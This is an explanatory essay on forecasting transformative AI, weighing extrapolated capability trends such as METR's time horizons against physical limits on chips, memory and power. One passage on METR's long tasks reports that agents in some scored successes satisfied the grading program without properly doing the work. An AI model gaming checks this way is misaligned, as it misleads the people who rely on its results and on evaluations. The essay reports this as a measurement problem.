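# Physical limits and extrapolated trends in arguments about transformative AI

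## What is being extrapolated and what is being counted

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters use two kinds of evidence to predict when it will arrive, and they call the predicted date a timeline. Some extrapolate from the measured abilities of AI systems, which have grown exponentially for years. Others estimate how fast the world can add the chips, memory, electricity and buildings that AI needs. The two methods can give different dates, and some writers who use the second conclude that the most ambitious forms of AI will never arrive.

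Much of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches people across nearly all tasks, but definitions differ on which tasks count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) requires only that AI do non-physical tasks as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. A stricter definition would also include physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery. The choice matters to any argument about physical limits, because AI that does physical work needs robots as well as data centres.

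### Three ways to forecast

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. This happens whenever its growth is proportional to what already exists, as when the returns on one investment pay for the next. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth makes a straight line, which is easy to extend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from a research organisation that gathers data on AI, recommends this kind of extrapolation as the baseline. The forecaster measures recent growth, looks into its causes, and assumes it will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

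Another forecaster might fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then flattens. The standard example is the logistic curve:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t₀* the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *t₀*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is approximately the exponential *L* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t₀*)). Both curves therefore fit early data about equally well, and those data are least useful for estimating the ceiling, the number people most want to know. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of growth that levelled off and one of growth that continued. Passenger aircraft speeds climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots, while under Moore's law the computing power of chips doubled about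 every two years for five decades.

Whether a curve flattens also depends on what the vertical axis measures. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has a maximum score of 100%, so its curve must flatten however good the models become. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. It assumes that a model's score is a logistic function of α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope particular to that benchmark. Each benchmark then has its own S-curve, while the capability of the best models rises in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The method does not force that line to be straight, because the fit does not use release dates. However, it reduces all of a model's abilities to a single number, and the benchmarks lean towards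 mathematics and reasoning.

Counting inputs starts with wafers, memory and megawatts and works out how much computing they allow. It can reveal limits that a fitted curve hides. *AI in 2030* put the growth of training compute for the largest models at 4–5× a year, but the growth of all installed AI computing capacity at only 2.3×. Training compute could grow faster for some years because one large training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity, but that share cannot pass 100%. The method's weakness is that it estimates only the amount of computing. Predicting what an AI of 2030 will be able to do also requires a fitted curve.

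### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. A chip's speed is the number of operations it does per second, or FLOP/s. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly 16,000 years to do that much calculation, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would need about two months.

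Training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year. The recent part of the trend is the least certain, because companies with closed models have disclosed little since early 2025.

This growth is the product of more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has lengthened by about 1.4× a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, a length the trend reaches around 2027. Raw performance per chip has risen about 1.6× a year. Dividing the 5× annual growth by both leaves roughly 2.2× for the number of chips and how fully developers use them. If run lengths stopped growing, with nothing to compensate, growth would slow from 5× to about 3.6×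 a year. Developers could make up the difference with still more chips, which factories would have to produce.

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given result takes. This is algorithmic progress, and researchers express it as a yearly factor: at 3× a year, a model that takes 900 units of compute to train today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Measuring the factor is much harder than measuring compute. Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

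*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* the capability gained from more compute with the methods unchanged, and *b* the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to a single recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Because *k* sits in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it do great damage. One Llama family implies 4× a year and another 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

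Other estimates vary just as widely, and the evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year." *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers 3.5× a year from the length of tasks that AI can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3× a year for the efficiency of running models, rather than training them, after removing the fall in hardware prices. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviewed most of this work in early 2026, estimates 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It adds that much of the gain probably comes from better training data, which makes "algorithmic" something of a misnomer.

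Effective compute combines the two trends: it is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. MacAskill multiplies 4.5× by 3× to get growth of more than 10× a year. With the newer figure for compute, and the same cautious figure for algorithms, the sum is

5 × 3 = 15

so effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year, a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about two and a half years. Now suppose that a chip shortage halves the growth of physical compute to 2.5×. The product falls to 7.5, and the same thousandfold increase takes nearly three and a half years. The delay is real but modest, and it would be smaller still if algorithms improve at 10× a year.

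This arithmetic treats the two factors as independent, and they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured the effect. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than 2×, and together they came to less than 10×. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older neural-network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at a loose performance target to 29× at a stricter one. By their extrapolation, this switch and one other scale-dependent change account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. If so, much of the algorithmic progress came from a few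 old ideas that became more effective as compute grew, and part of it would stop if compute stopped growing.

However, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. It is safest to read the fifteenfold figure as a rate observed while both factors were growing.

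### From the lithography machine to the power station

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips but have other companies make them. Fabrication depends on the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tool, a 165-ton machine that prints features on silicon that are smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes it.

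The main user of these tools is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication capacity. It makes logic wafers, which are discs of silicon covered in processor circuits, and cuts them into dies. This happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked in layers and placed right beside it, to receive data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and by the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory makers want EUV tools too, and customers have reportedly offered to buy them for SK Hynix. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on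 a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections in so small a space. This step comes about eight weeks before shipment.

The finished chips are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks in a data centre. At this stage, the lead time from the decision to build to first use stretches from weeks to years. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. A gigawatt could therefore power a million chips at most, and fewer once cooling and networking are included. Forecasters often measure capacity in gigawatts of AI chips, where one gigawatt means the number of chips that draws that much power when installed. If neither the grid nor a new power station can supply that power, the chips stay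 unused in a warehouse.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Every AI chip needs all of these inputs, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Hence the rule:

output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per unit)

In a hypothetical year, there are enough logic wafers for 30 million chips, enough CoWoS packaging capacity for 15 million and enough HBM for 12 million. The binding constraint is the input that allows the fewest chips, which here is HBM, so the industry ships 12 million. Doubling the wafer supply would add no chips. Raising the HBM supply by half would add only 3 million, because packaging capacity would run out at 15 million.

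The actual figures for 2025 were similar. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. An AI company that needed more logic dies could outbid smartphone makers for them, but one that needed more HBM had almost no buyers outside AI to outbid. "Supply" in the formula therefore means the amount AI buyers can obtain, which may be much more than they use now.

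The binding constraint also changes over time. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and memory became the main shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. The supply of advanced logic may tighten next, as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The amount of each input needed per chip changes too. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the older H200, so the same supply of memory equips about half as many chips, although each does more work. A forecast based on one input gives only an upper bound, and one that assumes today's bottleneck won't ease will usually be too low, because shortages give companies a reason to build factories.

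### Four claims about limits

"AI will run into physical limits" can mean at least four things. One is simply that a limit exists, which hardly anyone denies, since matter and energy are finite. We can't tell from this alone whether AI will reach the limit this decade or this century.

Bengio and colleagues judge that the compute used per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy. They are much less sure about later years.

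Saying that a limit binds below the level of compute needed for transformative AI is a further step, because nobody knows what that level is. *AI in 2030* is confident in scaling but concedes that it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would need. Without that number, no one can show that the ceiling is too low or that it is high enough.

A limit can slow growth without stopping it. Memory was a binding constraint in 2025, yet the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a future slowdown of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow little faster than the chip industry.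 The essay does not predict that growth will stop even then, because constant spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

### The four positions

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will have stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated, and each outcome has its advocates. Those who trust the trend hold that the capability curve is the best guide to future progress and that anyone who expects a departure from it should give a specific reason. Hardware sceptics hold that chips have little room left to improve and will reach their limit before AGI is possible. A third group, who count inputs, think that factories, memory and power determine how fast AI advances but not how far it eventually goes. Those who expect a takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own development, think the limits are too distant to prevent one, partly because AI could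 improve its own software on existing chips.

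## The case for extrapolating the capability trend

Forecasters who trust the trend point out that the abilities of the best AI systems have grown exponentially for about seven years, and kept growing through 2024, when many observers thought progress had stalled. They argue that nobody has given a good reason for the growth to stop at any particular date, though they don't claim it will last forever.

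The argument needs a measure of ability that has no maximum score. Most forecasters use one from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which is critical of METR's chart.

### How METR builds the curve

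*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from small steps in a programmer's day to research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

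METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. This S-curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it has no bearing on whether progress flattens over the years.

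The last step is to plot log *h* against each model's release date and fit a straight line through the leading models. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth. The line fitted the 2025 data with an *R*² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the AI usually spends much less time on them. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could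 do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

A doubling every seven months is growth of 3.3× a year. Kwa and colleagues projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 170 hours, which is 7.4 doublings longer. At seven months each, those doublings take a little over four years, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029.

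### The doubling time now

The growth rate has since risen. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time over the whole period did not change, but the estimate for recent years became considerably shorter.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
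|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But even on the old tasks, growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run rate. By October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

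Even forecasters who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 if it doubled every 129 days, or in early 2028 at the slower long-run rate.

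However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge such a model, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest. Metavert reports that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successful on tasks over eight hours, reviewers judged that the agent had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the task. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

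In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that growth is still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating to transformative AI therefore depends on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgment, which is still an open question.

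### How well the measurement holds up

Extrapolating the trend in AI time horizons depends on the time horizon being a good measure of capability, and statisticians have found faults in it. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated from the data how difficulty varies with human time, and found that it hardly varies between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that went from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore improved much less than a model that went from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gained a factor of ten. Their method also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

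The trend largely holds after this correction. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (*R*² = 0.996). They do not dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that the method does not force it, because it estimates horizons without using release dates. They do warn that difficulty may also rise unevenly with length among longer tasks. If tasks of one to four weeks were about equally hard for an AI, the horizon would jump from one week to four with little real progress. If difficulty rose steeply over some range of lengths, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

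In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the times people took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons are far less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more capable people, but this remains untested.

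A more fundamental objection is that exponential growth in task length, measured in minutes, is not the same as exponential growth in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps as a thermometer does, so claims about how fast AI is improving lack a proper scale. This is right, but it counts equally against claims that AI is "hitting a wall". It also matters less for forecasts about a threshold. A prediction that AI will do month-long software projects in 2027 can be right or wrong however the scale is spaced below that point.

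The most direct challenge to the trend comes from work outside the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own explanations give reason to expect some gap, since its tasks are self-contained and real work is messier. If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at the recent rate.

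Naam also found, more seriously, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the chart has the wrong slope for real work as well as the wrong level. So far the finding rests on a few months of data from one company, and on horizons that Naam converted from a different index because METR had not measured the newest models. Another year of such data would be more useful than any further refinement of the chart.

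### Counting orders of magnitude

An older version of the argument starts from the inputs to the models. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would exceed human intelligence on nearly all tasks by 2027. He counted gains in orders of magnitude. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster can add up the yearly gains from separate sources to project the total.

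The method is to add the growth rates from the previous section and compare the total with a past jump whose effects are known. Compute growing 5× a year adds 0.7 orders of magnitude annually and algorithms improving 3× a year add 0.5, so effective compute grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. It grew by roughly 5.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4 in 2023. At 1.2 a year, another jump of that size would take a little over four and a half years and arrive in late 2027. Aschenbrenner also added the gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing easily fixed limitations, such as a model's lack of memory or its inability to use a computer.

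The orders of magnitude can be added up reliably, but their effect on AI's abilities is much less certain. The method assumes that the next 5.5 orders of magnitude will improve AI as much as the last 5.5 did, and that an improvement of that size is enough to pass human ability. Neither assumption follows from any measurement of compute.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) agrees that AI will soon outsmart people and will then improve its own algorithms. It disputes that the explosion of scientific and economic progress Aschenbrenner expected will follow, and gives energy and data as its two reasons.

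Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt. He thought natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could cover even the larger figure. The Nautilus reply argues that the wells would be easier to provide than everything else a 100-gigawatt cluster needs. Producing more of every component would take more factories, permits and workers, which would mean changing much of the world economy within six years. It argues that these changes, together with the robot workforce Aschenbrenner imagined, will take decades.

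One objection concerns data. Models have already absorbed most of the useful material online, but they lack knowledge that people have never written down and physical facts that no video contains. Aschenbrenner's answer was to send out robots to collect this information. But building the robots requires factories, which in turn require materials. If more robots are to mine those materials, the plan is circular, because it needs a robot workforce in order to create one.

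The energy objection is the stronger of the two, and unlike most doubts about the trend, it includes specific quantities and dates. But the dates are 2028 and 2030, so it does little against a forecast of AGI in 2027. The data objection has become weaker because, since 2024, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers, so for mathematics and code a developer can produce new training material without finding more text. The method is much harder to apply to tasks where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear, and those are the tasks on which METR still finds models weak. Nautilus was therefore wrong about how soon data would run short in some fields, but may still be right about others.

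### A default for trends that nobody fully understands

Many critics of extrapolation say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but give neither a quantity nor a date. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this is true but doesn't show when a given trend will bend. Epidemics level off when they run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record stopped rising once ramjets reached their limit and no one wanted to pay for anything faster. But he notes that forecasters of birth rates and solar power have repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not come when they expected.

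Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For processes that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have had to arrive at an extraordinarily special moment. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

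The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend of age *a* will last at least *s* more years only if that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *s*), and the chance of this is *a*/(*a* + *s*) itself. Hence

P(the trend ends within *s* years) = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *s*)

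This is the simplest case of a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old. The chance that it would end within two more years was therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The 22% figure depends on the choice of power *k* in the general Pareto formula, which raises 7/9 to that power. The calculation above sets *k* to 1, which makes the median remaining life seven years and the average infinite. But Alexander describes the rule as predicting another seven years "on average". That requires a *k* of 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. We have no AI-specific basis for choosing *k*, and Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means here.

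The starting date matters just as much. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's figures suggest that this happened around the start of 2024, when the doubling time shortened. By that count, the trend was a little over two years old when he wrote, and the rule gives a chance of nearly one half that it will change again within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether the trend will speed up, as it did last time, or slow down.

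More importantly, the rule is meant for someone who knows only the trend's age, and AI forecasters know more than that. Under the simple version, the risk that the trend ends falls each year it survives, from about 14% a year at age seven to 9% at age eleven. What is known about the inputs suggests that the risk rises instead. Developers have already planned and paid for much of the next few years' computing capacity. The limits described in the previous section, on the length of training runs and on the leading developers' share of the world's chips, come after that, and Bengio and colleagues were much less sure of compute growth after about 2030. On that evidence, Lindy's Law overestimates the chance of an early end and underestimates the chance of an end around 2030.

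The default remains a reasonable starting point for what is still poorly understood, such as why bigger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. A forecaster can then adjust it for each input that can be counted. The default also doesn't especially favour the trend, since without adjustment it gives a better than one in three chance (1 − 7/11) that the trend ends within four years.

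Alexander uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who is sure that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of how AI progresses, they should say what it assumes about data centres and algorithms and where other forecasters went wrong. If they are treating AI as a black box, they should explain why they reject the default. This argument works against the slogan, but it has less force against someone who doubts the measure. Naam, for example, can accept that the test-suite trend will continue and still expect progress on real work to lag far behind. A forecaster who is sure that the line *will* reach a given level also needs a model.

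### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

Some sceptics do propose a specific curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as leading, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, after which growth slows. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, eight months after this estimated turning point.

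The plateau in the paper's plot works out to a little over three hours. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and this one is steepest in June 2025. The two leading models released on either side of that date were o3, at 94 minutes on METR's original tasks, and Grok 4, at 109, so half the ceiling is about 100 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model, in which a language model's ability is its basic skill multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that developers began training into models in 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. Growth in basic skill peaked in November 2024, and growth in reasoning was forecast to peak in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of successive S-curves can look exponential as long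 as new ones keep starting, but levels off after the last. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend line is assuming that breakthroughs will continue.

By the paper's measure, the simple sigmoid fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But that comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour model counts far more than a 100% error on a model from 2020, so the result depends on a few recent models. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and the paper judged both curves on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative to be tested against later data.

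Within two weeks, new data contradicted the simple sigmoid. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and in March corrected it to about 12. Even the corrected figure is more than three times the sigmoid's ceiling, and the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is also above the ceiling. In December METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, but the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. The more elaborate model also did poorly, since Opus 4.6 came in above the METR exponential that the model was tracking at the time. But one strong result doesn't count against its central idea, that progress depends on a supply of new methods, because Opus 4.6 may itself be the product of a new method.

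The fitted curve was wrong because it extended a real seven-month slowdown, visible in the last few data points, into a permanent ceiling. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the best horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, a doubling time of about 247 days. On the same tasks, the doubling time for the trend since 2024 had been 109 days.

### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

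The mistake is hard to avoid, and the logistic formula from the previous section shows why. With *L* as the ceiling and *r* as the early growth rate, differentiating it gives

d*y*/d*t* = *r* *y* (1 − *y*/*L*)

and dividing by *y* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = *r* (1 − *y*/*L*)

The growth rate falls only in proportion to *y*/*L*, the share of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of its original rate. The table applies this to a time horizon that initially doubled every 196 days, the long-run figure.

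| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 198 days |
| 5% | 95% | 206 days |
| 10% | 90% | 218 days |
| 25% | 75% | 261 days |
| 50% | 50% | 392 days |

METR's 95% interval for that doubling time, on the original tasks, was 162 to 223 days. A horizon already at a tenth of its ceiling would double every 218 days, which is within the interval, so METR could not have distinguished such a curve from one with no ceiling. The slowdown would be even harder to detect in practice, because METR's figure averages over earlier years, when the horizon was a smaller share of its ceiling.

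Suppose the best horizon is 12 hours. A ceiling of 100 hours would limit AI to tasks that take a person two or three weeks, while a ceiling of 10,000 hours would allow projects that take about five years. The horizon would now be growing at 88% of its original rate under the lower ceiling and at 99.9% under the higher one. A hundredfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the current growth rate by only about 12 percentage points, which one slow half-year or one strong model can hide. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because, when only the early part of the curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

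Under this formula, an unbroken exponential is good evidence about next year but weak evidence about five years from now. It does rule out a ceiling just above the present level, because a horizon at 80% of its ceiling would be growing at a fifth of its original rate, and METR's measurements show no such slowdown. But at a doubling time of 129 days, raising the ceiling a hundredfold postpones the slowdown by only 2.3 years. The growth rate would fall below METR's current interval when the horizon reached about 18% of the ceiling, only about nine months before the curve's steepest point.

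A fitted sigmoid is therefore as much an extrapolation as a fitted exponential. Both assume a shape and extend past results along it, but the sigmoid also has a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted doesn't account for chips, power stations or training data, so neither its failure in February 2026 nor a success would be evidence about whether those will run short. An argument from inputs gives a reason for where it places the ceiling, such as the number of wafers a factory can make or the power a grid can deliver, and it can be checked before progress slows.

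## The case that hardware limits rule out AGI

Some writers who count inputs reach a much stronger conclusion than a delay. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argues that computer hardware has almost no room left to improve and that AI will hit this limit before it becomes AGI. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is best known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. His argument has five premises:

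1. Computation is physical. A computer must bring pieces of data together before it can combine them, which takes space, time and energy.
2. Moving data costs more as systems grow, while arithmetic keeps getting cheaper.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
4. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then they have gained only from one-off features, which are nearly used up.
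5. Developers therefore have one or perhaps two years of scaling left before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

He defines AGI as AI that can do everything people do, including economically meaningful physical work. He expects robots to fall short because data about the physical world are too expensive to collect. He also says that factories are already automated and that most of the unsolved problems in robotics aren't worth solving. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that physical tasks make up the largest sector of the economy. If the unsolved tasks have little value, an AI could fail at them and still do all the physical work that matters economically. If they have a lot of value, companies have a reason to pay for the data. AGI in MacAskill's sense doesn't require robots, so only the hardware premises are evidence against it.

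Dan Fu replied within a week in a post, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU, at the AI cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises the post, he accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks today's systems are far from them. He argues that developers use only a fraction of their chips' capacity, have barely begun to train with lower-precision number formats, and had so far released only models trained on older hardware.

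### Why memory holds back the arithmetic

Dettmers uses a chip's caches, the small stores of data built into a processor, to show how distance slows data movement. The L1, L2 and L3 caches use the same technology, but L2 and L3 are slower because they are larger and farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. On a flat chip, a store with four times the capacity covers four times the area, so its far edge is about twice as distant. Shrinking transistors improves arithmetic more than it improves data movement, and designers have given memory a growing share of the chip, until it fills almost all of the area. Dettmers says that a chip doing 10¹⁹ operations a second would be easy to make but useless, because memory could not supply data fast enough.

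John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that massive parallelism hides the delay in reaching distant memory, since a chip can work on something else while it waits. But parallelism can't make up for a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers each second.

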